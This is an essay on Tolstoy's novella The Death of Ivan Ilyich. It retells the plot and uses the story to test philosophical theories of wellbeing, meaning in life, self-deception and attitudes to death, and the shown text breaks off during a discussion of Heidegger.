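# Tolstoy's The Death of Ivan Ilyich in the philosophy of wellbeing, meaning and death

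## The story and the questions philosophers take from it

*The Death of Ivan Ilyich* is a novella that the Russian writer Leo Tolstoy (1828–1910) published in 1886. Its hero, a judge with a successful and agreeable career, falls ill and dies at forty-five. For most of his life he thinks he is living well, but in his last weeks he comes to believe that his whole life was wrong. Philosophers have returned to the book because of this reversal, since anyone with a theory of what makes a life go well needs to explain which opinion was right. The book has twelve short chapters, and Louise and Aylmer Maude's English translation is free to read as the University of Minnesota Libraries' *An English Translation of “The Death of Ivan Ilich”*.

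### The plot

Tolstoy begins the story after Ivan Ilyich has died. In chapter I, some judges and lawyers read of their colleague's death in the newspaper during a break in a trial. Each thinks at once about the vacancy. One man expects to earn an extra 800 rubles a year, and another, Peter Ivanovich, hopes to get his brother-in-law transferred. They also take comfort in the thought that "it is he who is dead and not I". Peter Ivanovich goes to pay his respects, but he is unsure how long to keep crossing himself and would rather be playing bridge. The widow weeps, then tries to find out whether she can get a larger grant from the government. When she mentions that her husband screamed for three days before he died, Peter Ivanovich is briefly terrified for himself. He recovers by reflecting that this happened to Ivan Ilyich and not to him, then goes to play cards, arriving as the first rubber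 ends.

Chapter II goes back to the start of Ivan Ilyich's life. He is the second of three sons of a well-paid Petersburg official with little to do. At law school he does things that disgust him, but stops being troubled when he sees that people of good position do them too. When he graduates, he hangs a medallion on his watch-chain with the motto *respice finem*, "look to the end". He serves a provincial governor, then becomes an examining magistrate in the reformed courts. He is good at the work, being honest, courteous and able to write up any case without showing his own opinion. He enjoys knowing that he could crush people, and also enjoys being gentle with them. He marries Praskovya Fedorovna partly because it pleases him and partly because the people above him approve. Her first pregnancy brings jealousy and scenes, and he retreats into his work, wanting only dinner, a housewife,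 a bed and outward propriety from home. Three of the children die, and each time Tolstoy mentions it in half a sentence.

In 1880 his superiors pass him over for a judgeship, and he finds he cannot live on 3,500 rubles a year (III). He sets off for Petersburg to find almost any post that pays 5,000. A reshuffle at the ministry happens to bring a friend into power, he gets his 5,000, and he is "completely happy". He goes ahead of his family to furnish the new house, climbs a stepladder to show an upholsterer how he wants the curtains draped, slips, and knocks his side against the knob of the window frame. The pain soon passes, and he writes home that he feels fifteen years younger. The house looks like every other house whose owners have moderate means and want to seem rich, though he thinks it exceptional. His life settles into mornings at court, little dinners, and bridge, his greatest pleasure.

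Then he notices a strange taste in his mouth and a discomfort in his left side (IV). The doctors cannot agree on a diagnosis. One weighs a floating kidney against chronic catarrh and appendicitis, with the same air that Ivan Ilyich adopts towards an accused man. By chapter VI he knows that he is dying but cannot take it in, because the textbook syllogism about the mortality of Caius had never seemed to apply to him. His family and doctors pretend that he is merely ill, but Gerasim, a young peasant who assists the butler, says openly that everybody dies. Gerasim also empties the commode and sits up at night with the sick man's legs on his shoulders, which eases the pain (VII). Over the final weeks Ivan Ilyich reviews his past and, after much resistance, admits that he has not lived as he should. He then screams for three days. Two hours before he dies, his hand falls on his schoolboy son's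 head, he feels sorry for the boy and for his wife, and he finds light in place of the death he had feared (XII).

About sixteen months pass between Ivan Ilyich's fall and his death. Tolstoy dates the lost promotion to 1880, has Ivan Ilyich start his new job on 10 September, and has the decorating continue until mid-October, so the fall happens around September or early October 1880. The death notice in chapter I gives 4 February 1882. Gerald Lang's *What Does Ivan Ilyich Need To Be Rescued From?* (2014) puts the accident in September and has Ivan Ilyich dead by February, several months later, which gets the months about right but omits a year. The illness itself fills only the last three or four months. Two months of consultations pass before a New Year (V), which must be that of 1882, chapter VII reaches the "third month", and two more fortnights pass in chapters X and XI.

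Roughly a year, then, passes between the fall and the first symptoms, during which "life flowed pleasantly" (III). Tolstoy never states this, and he was not careful with dates. Seventeen years of marriage by 1880 would put the wedding in 1863, yet Ivan Ilyich meets his wife two years into a post in which he is among the first to apply a legal code of 1864. Still, the printed dates are the best evidence there is, and they matter to anyone assessing his life before he fell ill. They give him a good year at the height of his career, whereas Lang's timetable leaves him hardly any time to enjoy the house.

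### Tolstoy's crisis and the first readers

Tolstoy had gone through a crisis of his own in the later 1870s, and nothing in his circumstances seemed to account for it. He writes in *A Confession* that he was not yet fifty, healthy, famous, rich in land and happily married, yet he hid a cord from himself so that he would not hang himself with it. He was troubled by the same question about every project. He would have 6,000 desyatinas of land (about 6,500 hectares) and 300 horses, and what then? He would be more famous than Shakespeare, and what of it? He reasoned that sickness and death would come to him and to everyone he loved, and that his affairs, whatever they were, would sooner or later be forgotten, so he could find no reasonable meaning in any single action or in his life as a whole.

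He retells an Eastern fable to show how this felt. A traveller escapes a wild beast by climbing into a dry well, sees a dragon waiting at the bottom, and clings to a twig while two mice, one black and one white, gnaw at its stem. He sees drops of honey on the leaves and licks them. The mice stand for night and day, and the honey for Tolstoy's family and his writing, which no longer tasted sweet to him. He looked for an answer in the natural sciences, which did not address his question, and in philosophy, where he found it only restated. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* recounts, he finally settled on faith in God, a kind of knowledge that he thought unlearned peasants had possessed all along. Gerasim seems to be such a peasant.

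Tolstoy likens his own crisis to a mortal disease that begins with trivial signs, which the sick man ignores, and gradually worsens until he sees that it is death. Ivan's illness follows the same course in Chapters IV and V. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Introduction*, the critic David Matual has set out many such parallels, and Tolstoy wrote his treatise *On Life* immediately after the novella. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both works as stages in working out the same answer, that faith, work, service to others and unselfish love make a life meaningful, and that wealth and status contribute nothing.

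The memoir's argument differs somewhat from the novella's complaint, though. In *A Confession*, death threatens the meaning of every life, including a great writer's. In chapter XI of the novella, Ivan Ilyich is tormented by the thought that his own life in particular was wrong. That thought would no longer hurt if all lives were equally pointless, since Gerasim would then be no better off than his master. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its reading list on life's meaning, describes the story as a portrait of the sense that one's life is meaningless "in the face of death". That description fits chapters IX and X, where he can find no purpose in his suffering, better than it fits the last two.

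The first critics said little about death. N. K. Mikhailovsky, a populist, thought the novella a "fine story" but "not of the first rank in artistic beauty", while a reviewer called Lisovsky declared in 1888 that it had no parallel in Russian literature. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries' introduction, contemporaries generally read it as an unflattering commentary on the morals of the privileged classes, and Soviet critics later made this a main theme. The novella does satirize a class, both in the colleagues who count promotions over a damp newspaper and in the drawing-room that resembles all other drawing-rooms. But a reader who sees only satire can take comfort that all this happened to Russian officials in the 1880s, much as Peter Ivanovich reassures himself at the funeral. Twentieth-century readers were less inclined to read it only as satire. William Barrett called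 it "a basic scripture of existentialist thought", and in 1978 the philosopher John Donnelly used it to work out his own view of morality, objecting that Tolstoy's moral tone was unrealistically absolute.

### Wellbeing and meaning

Philosophers who discuss the story usually begin by distinguishing several things that Tolstoy does not separate. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from how moral or admirable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good but still leaves open whether making it was good for the giver.

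Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if well informed. In objective-list theories, some things, such as love, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents these three as the standard options and also mentions life-satisfaction theory, which L. W. Sumner has defended and on which a life goes well to the extent that the person judges it favourably as a whole. Ivan Ilyich is an awkward case for life-satisfaction theory because he judges his life twice and the judgements conflict. Philosophers also disagree about whether the order of the good things in a life matters as well as their total. If it does, a life that improves might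 be better than one that declines with the same total.

Meaning in life is what makes a life worthwhile or significant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026), most philosophers who write on it treat it as a matter of degree and as distinct from both happiness and moral rightness. Someone who spent their whole life in Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that supplies convincing illusions of whatever one likes, could be happy, yet few people would call that life meaningful. Becoming an excellent dancer may add meaning to a life without making the dancer more virtuous. A minority think that meaning is just wellbeing, understood objectively.

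These distinctions matter for interpreting the question that torments Ivan Ilyich, "What if my whole life has been wrong?" (XI). He might mean that his life was bad for him, that it was immoral, or that it amounted to nothing. Tolstoy had little reason to separate these claims, since he held that love and service gave a life its meaning. Readers who do not share that view have to separate them, because evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

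### Three questions, and what a story can settle

Can a life seem good to the person living it and still go badly for that person? Until he falls ill, Ivan Ilyich has his pleasures, gets most of the promotions he wants and approves of how his life is going. Anyone who thinks it was going badly must therefore say what was missing.

One question is whether Ivan Ilyich was deceiving himself. Self-deception is holding a false belief, against evidence one has, because one is motivated to hold it. Ivan had evidence about his marriage and his mortality, but he may have failed to notice it without having any motive to miss it.

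Philosophers also ask whether Ivan's final judgement is reliable. A deathbed verdict, a dying person's judgement of their life as a whole, might come from unusual clarity, or from pain and a wish to mind dying less. Frances Kamm (2003), in *Rescuing Ivan Ilych*, holds that accepting the verdict is what rescues him. Lang suspects that he disparages his life because he is about to lose it. The answers to these questions partly depend on one another. If the verdict is worthless as evidence, the case against his earlier life has to rest on what Tolstoy tells us about the healthy years, mostly in chapters II and III. If he was deceiving himself throughout those years, his contentment at the time also counts for less.

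A story can be quite a good test of a theory in this debate. Tolstoy fixes the facts of a life, so a philosopher can work out what a theory implies about it and compare the result with a considered opinion of how that life went. If the two conflict, the philosopher has to revise one of them. It does not matter that Ivan Ilyich never existed, just as it does not matter that nobody has built the experience machine. The reader also knows much more about him than about the person in the machine, including what he thinks while sorting his diamonds in a card game.

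Ivan Ilyich is fictional, so his case cannot show how many contented people live as he did, how often dying people turn against their pasts, or whether their fear lifts at the end. Some interpreters have nevertheless used the novella as this kind of evidence. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries' introduction, Y. J. Dayananda found in it all five of the stages of dying described by the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, and in 1972 took the match as corroborating her research. But a fictional death is not further evidence about real patients. Lang is more careful. He doubts that the case is a universal template for responses to dying, and claims only that it should persuade us that we are vulnerable to the same mistakes. Even this is slightly more than the story can support. Tolstoy can make a mistake intelligible, and readers may recognise it in themselves, but finding out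 how prone people are to it requires studying people who are dying.

The narrator raises a different problem because he judges Ivan Ilyich's life himself. Chapter II opens by calling the life "most simple and most ordinary and therefore most terrible", before giving any account of it. In chapter IX, when Ivan Ilyich dismisses the idea that he has not lived as he ought, the narrator calls that idea "the sole solution of all the riddles of life and death". Edward Wasiolek has defended this practice against critics who prefer the indirectness of Henry James. He argues that Tolstoy means to interpret events as well as tell them, and that readers should take him on those terms. That seems fair as literary criticism, but it makes the story harder to use for testing theories, since readers may be convinced that the life went badly only because the narrator says so.

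The remedy is to separate what an author can stipulate from what he can only assert. Tolstoy can make it true in the story that Ivan Ilyich enjoys bridge above everything, or that his wife comes to wish him dead, but he can't make a life of this kind terrible just by saying that it is. Lang accordingly rejects the narrator's view of the servant Gerasim. The narrator presents Gerasim's company as something close to the tenderness that Ivan Ilyich longs for, while Lang sees a master who has found one person he can treat as furniture. It is harder to correct for Tolstoy's choice of what to include. Only about a quarter of the text deals with the life before the illness, and Tolstoy had reached his own conclusions about such lives some years before he chose what went into it.

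## Whether Ivan's life went badly before he fell ill: the theories tested

Chapters II and III contain a fair amount of evidence that Ivan Ilyich is living well, if the reader sets aside the narrator's opinion. He comes home from court feeling like a first violin who has played his part precisely. He is proud of his honesty in office, and he usually wins at cards. Peter Ivanovich, who has known him since boyhood, feels under an obligation to him (I). His 1880 appointment puts him two steps above his former colleagues and brings 3,500 rubles for moving costs on top of his salary.

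The same chapters describe much unhappiness. Ivan Ilyich and his wife live in "veiled hostility" with short truces. Even in the good year after the move, a quarrel over leftover cakes and a forty-five-ruble bill ends with him hinting at divorce. When two of the children die, Tolstoy adds only that family life became "still more unpleasant for him". Lang infers that the deaths did not greatly disturb him. That is plausible, because the narration here stays close to Ivan Ilyich's point of view. But the fact that Tolstoy describes no grief is weak evidence that Ivan Ilyich felt none.

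In 1880 Ivan is in debt and thinks that everyone has abandoned him. He takes leave in the country to save money. Without his work, he is bored for the first time in his life and falls into "intolerable depression". The new post cures this, at least while he is busy, but once he has finished arranging the house, life turns "rather dull" until new acquaintances and habits fill it. So his life did not always feel good, and a reader who thinks it went badly may only be responding to the parts that felt bad.

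### If the fall had killed him

Tolstoy comes close to supplying a cleaner case when Ivan Ilyich tells his family how he slipped from the stepladder and remarks that "Another man might have been killed" (III). If the fall had killed him on the spot, he would have died at forty-three or forty-four, newly promoted and absorbed in decorating his new home. His life would still have included the bad marriage and the summer of 1880, but not the illness, the despair or the late change of mind. Anyone who thinks this shorter life also went badly has to find the fault in the healthy years.

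Lang discusses Ivan Ilyich at length but does not test each theory of wellbeing on him, and the theories' defenders mostly use other examples. We therefore have to infer what each theory implies about him. Hedonism is the easiest to apply because it allows some arithmetic. The invented figures used here are +5 for each of his first 44 years, an average that allows for the quarrels and debts, and −40 for his final year.

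| Version of the life (invented figures) | Sum | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fall kills him | 44 × 5 | +220 |
| He dies after one terrible year | 220 − 40 | +180 |
| He has one more good year, then four months of illness at the same yearly rate of −40 | 220 + 5 − 13 | +212 |
| As in the second row, but with ordinary years worth only +1 | 44 − 40 | +4 |

Hedonism counts even the actual life as good unless the last year outweighs all the others together, which on these figures means a score below −220. In the third row, which follows Tolstoy's dates more closely, the suffering of the illness would have to be about 135 times as intense as his ordinary contentment to cancel out the rest of his life. Three days of screaming may come to that much, but nobody has a reliable way of comparing such agony with a pleasant evening. The result also depends on how much he really enjoyed his ordinary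 years, as the fourth row shows.

Hedonism also implies that Ivan Ilyich would have been better off if the fall from the stepladder had killed him. Kamm, whom Lang quotes, suggests instead that people like him may have good in their lives only if they die in the right way. If that is true of Ivan Ilyich, he would have had no good in his life if he had died in the fall, which is hard to believe of someone who enjoyed his work and his friends' company for twenty years.

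David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* distinguishes how well someone is doing at a moment from how well a day, a year or a whole life goes for them, and examines how the two are related. A hedonist who judges Ivan's life by adding up the years assumes that how well it went is just the sum of how well he was doing at each moment, and needs to show that this is true.

Hedonists can defend their favourable verdict by pointing out that, although we may dislike Ivan Ilyich's snobbery, this is no evidence that he enjoyed his evenings less than he thought. Fletcher, in *Knowing What's Good for You*, describes a more extreme case, in which Delphine is happily married but her husband and all her friends are undercover police officers who only pretend to like her. Fletcher pities her, whereas a hedonist will tend to say that her life is very good as long as she never finds out. Ivan Ilyich's colleagues,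 by contrast, do like him, even if they think first of the vacancy when he dies.

A hedonist who follows John Stuart Mill could count the quality of pleasures as well as their quantity, and argue that Ivan Ilyich's were of low quality. Tolstoy attributes Ivan's pleasure in his work to ambition and his pleasure in society to vanity. But the hedonist would need a reason to think that a pleasure of vanity is worse for the person who has it, not just less admirable.

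### What he wanted

Desire theory also seems to favour the healthy years. Elkins, who reads the story for its lessons for lawyers, remarks that Ivan Ilyich got what he was after by most measures. Fletcher says that desire theorists will think Delphine is doing badly, because she wants real love and does not have it. Ivan Ilyich, by contrast, wants dinner, a housewife and a bed from his marriage, and he gets them. Tolstoy remarks that the distance from his wife might have grieved him if he had thought it wrong, but by then he regarded it as normal and even aimed at it (II). One desire may have gone unsatisfied without his knowledge. He tells his wife how much everybody in Petersburg liked him, and he may have wanted his colleagues to care about him as well as enjoy his company, but chapter I shows that they did not care very much.

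On the informed-desire version of the theory, how well Ivan Ilyich's life went depends on what he would have wanted if he had been informed, and that depends on what counts as information. Suppose someone had told him in 1880 how his colleagues would take his death. He would hardly have been shocked, since he thought about appointments as much as they did, and he would probably still have asked for his 5,000 rubles. Suppose instead he could have known what it feels like to confide in a friend, or to be comforted like a sick child, as he longs to be when he is ill (VII). He might then have wanted a different life. But illness changes what people need as well as what they know. A man with a broken leg wants crutches, but this doesn't show that he needed them before the accident.

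A desire theorist could instead discount Ivan's desires because of where they came from. Tolstoy writes that Ivan was drawn to people of high station "as a fly is drawn to the light" and adopted their views (II). If he wanted things only because they did, perhaps getting them did him less good. But most of us pick up our desires from the people around us, so a rule strict enough to exclude Ivan's desires would also exclude many of ours.

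### Which judgement counts

Life-satisfaction theory relies on a person's own judgement of their life, which psychologists commonly measure by asking them. The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes one well-known survey, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five simple questions, including whether one agrees that "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life." Ivan Ilyich would have disagreed in the summer of 1880, agreed that October, and disagreed again in his last weeks.

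If the theory averages his judgements over time, the result is favourable, because he was content for decades and despaired for only weeks. If it gives priority to his latest judgement, it implies that his life went badly. The joy he feels just before he dies is a mood rather than a favourable judgement of his whole life. Even then he thinks that his past was not the right thing, and he is happy only because this no longer matters (XII).

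Sumner can choose between a person's conflicting judgements of his own life because he counts only those that are informed and autonomous. But Ivan Ilyich took his opinions from his superiors when he was healthy and was in great pain when he was dying, so it is not obvious that either judgement qualifies. Jason Raibley instead assesses wellbeing by whether a person's values are fulfilled. That would not remove the difficulty if Kamm is right that Ivan Ilyich acquires new values at the end.

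If the fall had killed Ivan, his judgements of his life would hardly conflict. Outside the bad months of 1880, he thinks his life is going as it should, so the theory implies that it is good. A critic who disagrees has to give up the idea that a person's own opinion settles how well their life is going.

### Goods he did not want

Objective-list theorists can say that Ivan's life lacked love, close friendship, and perhaps an understanding of his own situation. Public Discourse (2025) takes this approach, arguing that he had a bad life because he neither gave nor received care or real love. The claim that he received none is not quite right, since his wife, Praskovya Fedorovna, fell in love with him. He could have had more love than he did, but he didn't want it. When she wanted his whole attention in the first months of her pregnancy, he found this unpleasant and went back to work (II).

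An objective-list theorist must also count Ivan's achievements in his favour. He was among the first to apply the new legal code, he did it skilfully and honestly, and his daughter "turned out well". Objective-list theorists rarely specify how much each good counts, so it is hard to say whether two decades of competent public service make up for a lack of intimacy. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries' introduction, the critics Boris Sorokin and Charles Glicksberg think what he lacked was faith, which many philosophers would leave off the list.

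The lack of a good such as love or friendship shows only that a life could have gone better, and it may still have gone quite well. *Maximizing Well-Being?* (Blog of the APA, 2017) holds that it is misguided even to ask what would make someone's life go as well as possible. One can agree and still ask whether Ivan Ilyich's life was good enough, but an objective-list theorist then has to say how much love and friendship is enough.

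Heathwood (2014) raises a more basic objection, that something benefits us only if we want it, like it or have some other positive attitude towards it. If someone feels no attraction to freedom, he asks, how could freedom in itself be good for them? One could ask the same about Ivan Ilyich and his wife's affection.

Kagan (2009) explores a view that avoids this objection, on which people are well off when they take pleasure in things that really are good. How well off they are depends on how much pleasure they take, how good the thing is and how fully they have it. Love that Ivan Ilyich did not enjoy would then have done him no good. His trouble would be that he took so much of his pleasure in things of little value, such as curtains. Kagan also requires a genuine connection between the pleasure and the good, including a belief that the thing enjoyed is good. Administering justice is good,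 and Ivan Ilyich enjoyed his job, but its chief attraction for him was knowing that he had power and could soften its effect (II). He also took pleasure in doing the work well, so on this view his wellbeing would probably be fairly modest.

In *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, Bronski (2025) defends a hybrid theory on which subjective and objective goods both make a life worth living. If a subjective good can count on its own, even playing bridge added something to Ivan Ilyich's life.

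A hedonist might accept that much but ask why a lack of love should make life worse for a man who did not miss it. Bronski's theory, like any objective-list theory, would need an answer to that.

### Bad for him, wrong, or meaningless

Readers recoil from Ivan Ilyich's life partly on moral grounds. He withdraws from his wife when she and the baby are ill and need his sympathy, and he helps to drive off the "shabby friends and relations" who call at the new house. The Virtue Blog describes his delight in being able to ruin people as the darker side of his pleasure-seeking, though Tolstoy says that he never abused the power. His coldness at home was bad for his wife and children but may have been quite good for him, since it left him "almost impervious to her grumbling" (II). It can therefore support the charge that he lived wrongly while counting against the claim that his life went badly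 for him.

A separate charge is that Ivan's life lacked meaning. On the best-known account, Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care deeply about something worth caring about and actively engage with it. Loving to smoke pot all day doesn't meet this standard because the activity isn't worth caring about so deeply, and neither does valuable work that people cannot identify with, such as that of some conscripted soldiers.

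Wolf supports the second condition with Richard Taylor's thought experiment about Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever roll a stone uphill, though it always rolls back down. Taylor imagines that the gods inject Sisyphus with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thinks this makes his life good, but Wolf replies that the work is as futile as before, and that Sisyphus must now be either deluded about it or too dull to notice. She then supposes that the stone scares off vultures that would attack a nearby town, but Sisyphus doesn't know this. She argues that this would not make his life more meaningful if he did not care about the benefit.

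Applying Wolf's account to Ivan Ilyich's career takes some extrapolation. One of her examples is a young lawyer who mistakes his defence of an unscrupulous company for a noble act of justice. Ivan has nearly the reverse problem. His work in the courts is worth doing, but he enjoys it largely for other reasons, and to that extent he is like Sisyphus with the vultures. However, Wolf also counts the pursuit of excellence as worthwhile, whether by a cellist or a pastry chef, and Ivan cares about handling a case well. On her account, his work probably gave his life some meaning.

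The house and the salary do less well by Wolf's standard. She thinks the effort people put into something should be in some proportion to its value, and Ivan Ilyich sits in court wondering whether his cornices should be straight or curved (III). When he looks for a post paying 5,000 rubles, he will accept one in a bank, a railway or the customs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* lists similar cases from another of her papers, including a farmer who buys land to grow corn to feed pigs to buy more land.

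Gerasim's work easily meets the second condition, since Wolf says that devotion to one needy person can give a life as much meaning as devotion to a crowd. It is less clear that he meets the first. He is a servant, and if he sits up all night only because his master wants him to, he resembles the conscripted soldier. But Tolstoy shows him helping willingly and saying that he doesn't grudge the trouble because everyone must die (VII). This suggests that he cares about Ivan as well as the job, but readers learn almost nothing about the rest of his life.

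Wolf also answers Heathwood's question. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, she thinks a lack of meaning is bad for people even if they have never wanted meaning, because living entirely for one's own satisfaction ignores the fact that this satisfaction does not matter all that much. A sceptic could agree that Ivan Ilyich overrated his own importance and still doubt that the mistake made his life worse for him.

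Wolf says that no one in particular decides what is worthwhile, and she warns against using her account to rank people's lives. She admits that she has no satisfactory theory of objective value. She also points out that people can underrate what they have done, as Tolstoy did when, for a time, he could see no value in his own books. He may have been too hard on Ivan as well.

### Mortality and the severity of the standard

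The claim that Ivan Ilyich's life was empty does not depend on the claim that death makes every life empty. We can separate the two by imagining that he never dies. If death was what made his life empty, it would no longer be empty, but if the fault lay in how he lived, immortality would only give him more of the same dinners and bridge. Lang reports that Kamm uses a similar thought about immortal people to argue that a wasted life would not become satisfactory by lasting for ever.

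But perhaps Tolstoy asks too much, as John Donnelly objected. Ivan Ilyich is vain and a poor husband, but he is also honest, hard-working and good company. If such a life is "most terrible", so are a great many others, and the standard no longer distinguishes him from someone who takes bribes or beats his children. Lang's description of average lives as flawed but "non-disastrous" seems to fit chapters II and III better.

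Tolstoy might reply that a great many people are indeed living terribly. Wolf accepts that whole societies can be wrong about what is valuable, so a common way of life may still be a bad one. But being common does not show that it is bad, so the narrator needs a further reason to call Ivan's life "most ordinary and therefore most terrible" (II).

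## Whether Ivan deceived himself about his death and his life

Ivan Ilyich thought well of his life until he was dying, but Tolstoy shows him hiding things from himself. In chapter VI he looks for "new screens" to put between himself and death, and in chapter XI he sees everything he lived for as "a terrible and huge deception". Whether he deceived himself depends partly on what self-deception involves, which philosophers disagree about.

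### Two puzzles about self-deception

Philosophers find self-deception puzzling because it is hard to see how people could lie to themselves. A liar believes one thing and gets another person to believe the opposite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* gives the example of William, who has deceived himself into thinking that he will be the next Marcel Proust. If William is both the liar and the victim, he must believe both that he will be the next Proust and that he won't, which philosophers call the static puzzle. The dynamic puzzle is that he must also have intended to mislead himself, but the attempt ought to fail if he knows that he intends this.

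Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs, and argued that the mind can keep the two apart. On his view, William can believe that he will be the next Proust and also believe that he won't, without ever combining the two beliefs into a single thought. Alfred Mele thinks that ordinary self-deception needs neither contradictory beliefs nor an intention to mislead, because a wish can bias how a person handles evidence. In his example, Sid is in love with his classmate Roz, and when she refuses to go out with him, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Some critics reply that this is only wishful thinking. But Sid has a motive for his false belief and good evidence against it, so he counts as deceiving himself.

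Ivan Ilyich might have deceived himself about whether he would ever die, whether he was already dying, or whether his life was good. The evidence is clearest about his illness.

### The illness

In chapter IV Ivan "made efforts to force himself to think that he was better". The dynamic puzzle seems to rule out this kind of deliberate attempt, yet it works as long as nothing upsets him. He can't see any decline from one day to the next, but he keeps consulting doctors, and each visit convinces him that he is getting worse. One night he lies in bed imagining that his appendix is healing and decides that he feels "much better". Then the pain returns, and he asks himself, "Why deceive myself?" (V).

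Mele's account better explains how Ivan deals with bad news. When a quarrel or a poor hand at bridge makes him feel worse, he tells himself that the medicine had just begun to work before the annoyance spoiled it (IV). He thus treats a symptom of the disease as evidence that the medicine was working. But he does not believe everything he would like to. When he catches himself believing in a cure by a wonder-working icon, he worries that his mind is weakening and drops the idea.

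José Luis Bermúdez has asked why, if wishes are enough to bias belief, people deceive themselves about some things and not others. Mele answers that how much evidence people demand depends on how bad it would be for them to believe something false or reject something true. That may explain why Ivan Ilyich didn't let himself believe in the wonder-working icon, since he would have had to stop thinking of himself as a sensible man.

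By chapter VI Ivan Ilyich knows that he is dying, and mostly he tries to distract himself. He goes to court, or moves an album to another corner of the drawing-room and argues about it with his wife and daughter. This is "all right, for then he did not think about It". His behaviour raises no dynamic puzzle, because people can knowingly keep busy to avoid thinking about something. Herbert Fingarette thinks that self-deceivers avoid spelling out to themselves whatever threatens their view of who they are, and avoid spelling out that they are doing so. Ivan Ilyich knows what his distractions are for, so on Fingarette's account he is no longer deceiving himself.

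The static puzzle rarely arises either. According to chapter X, Ivan has alternated between hope and despair ever since he first saw a doctor. A man who believes in the morning that he will recover, and in the evening that he will die, does not contradict himself at either time.

### Caius

In Chapter VI, Ivan Ilyich knows in the depth of his heart that he is dying, yet he "simply did not and could not grasp it". He remembers a syllogism from Kiesewetter's *Logic*: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. He accepts this argument, and to apply it to himself he need only replace Caius's name with his own. Since he grants that men are mortal, he could reject the new conclusion only by denying that he is a man.

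Ivan Ilyich comes close to deceiving himself about his death. He thinks that Caius, the man in the textbook example, was "man in the abstract", whereas he himself is "a creature quite, quite separate from all others", who remembers the smell of a striped leather ball and the rustle of his mother's dress. But having such memories doesn't make anyone less mortal. The University of Minnesota Libraries text keeps the name Caius, while Lang quotes a translation that has Julius Caesar, which makes it clearer that the man in the example was also a particular person with a mother of his own. Ivan Ilyich adds that his own death would be "too terrible", which is plainly wishful. He also thinks an inner voice would have warned him of it, which treats never having felt mortal as evidence that he isn't.

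But Ivan probably never believed he would live for ever. Tolstoy sums these thoughts up as "his feeling", and a man who wore a medallion inscribed with the advice to look to the end would surely have said, if asked, that he would die one day. He seems to have believed he was mortal without taking it in, so if self-deception requires a false belief, perhaps he was not deceiving himself about this.

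Peter Ivanovich is a better example of self-deception, and Mele's account fits him well. At the funeral, the reflection that such suffering "should not and could not happen to him" (I) calms his terror. This belief is false, he holds it against the evidence of a corpse in a nearby room, and his terror gives him a motive to hold it. He does not seem to have intended to mislead himself, because the reflection occurs to him "he did not himself know how".

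Frances Kamm attributes Ivan Ilyich's trouble with the syllogism about Caius to his lack of connection to others. In a passage quoted by Lang, she suggests that he would accept his mortality more easily if he took seriously that other people are as real to themselves as he is to himself. She adds that a true friend might not be able to separate himself from others. Some of the text supports her. Ivan Ilyich asks what Caius knew of the leather ball, as though nobody else had had a childhood. Peter Ivanovich takes fright at the thought of the suffering of a man he once knew as "a merry little boy", so a friend's life briefly makes his own death real to him.

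Lang is not convinced, pointing out that Ivan Ilyich is thoroughly absorbed in himself and still unprepared for his own death, so being absorbed in other people might not have made him understand theirs. But Ivan Ilyich had been thinking about his salary and his curtains, not his mortality. Someone who had sat with a dying friend would at least have had to think about death.

Lang also thinks it uncharitable to read the passage as a denial that other people are real. In his view, Ivan Ilyich is in anguish because he is not ready to die, and other people's deaths cannot make him ready. Chapter V supports this reading, because there Ivan Ilyich has no difficulty applying the same rule to himself and everybody else. Lying in the dark while guests sing in another room, he thinks, "I first, and they later, but it will be the same for them."

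Kamm and Lang are partly explaining different things. Kamm asks why Ivan finds it hard to accept that he will die, and Lang asks why he cannot reconcile himself to it. Caring about others might help a person accept that they will die but do little to reconcile them to it. Gerasim is only limited evidence that it helps with both. He looks after his master and says calmly that everyone will die, but he is young and healthy, and Tolstoy never shows him facing his own death.

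### Whether everyone dies alone

Lang thinks each person has to work out individually how to cope with death, and he defends the old saying that everyone dies alone. Shelly Kagan, in *Death* (2012), calls the saying "simple nonsense". If it means that nobody dies in company, it is false, because many people do. If it means that nobody dies as part of a joint undertaking, suicide pacts are counterexamples. Nobody can die another person's death for them, but nobody can eat another person's lunch for them either, and we do not say that everyone eats lunch alone.

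Lang replies that the saying combines this truism with the fact that death permanently removes people from everyone around them. Eating lunch doesn't do this, and neither does choosing a career or a spouse, though those choices also call for serious thought. A person who expects to lose everybody will probably feel cut off from them. This explains why people find the saying apt, but it doesn't quite answer Kagan, who was looking for something necessarily true of death. Someone who dies unexpectedly in their sleep never has this feeling.

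The prospect of death does not seem to account for all of Ivan Ilyich's loneliness either. Tolstoy writes that the loneliness could not have been more complete at the bottom of the sea (X), yet Gerasim's company comforts him (VII). Much of it probably came from how his family treated him.

### Heidegger and "one dies"

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger traced the failure to take in one's own death to ordinary social life. He thought that most people live as *das Man* dictates. He made the term from the German pronoun for "one", as in "one does not do that". Walter Kaufmann, in *Existentialism and Death* (1959), translates it as "the One" and describes it as the despot that rules everyday life. People readily agree that "one dies" because the phrase refers to nobody in particular. In Heidegger's words, the everyday view is that death will come "sometime, but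 not right away".

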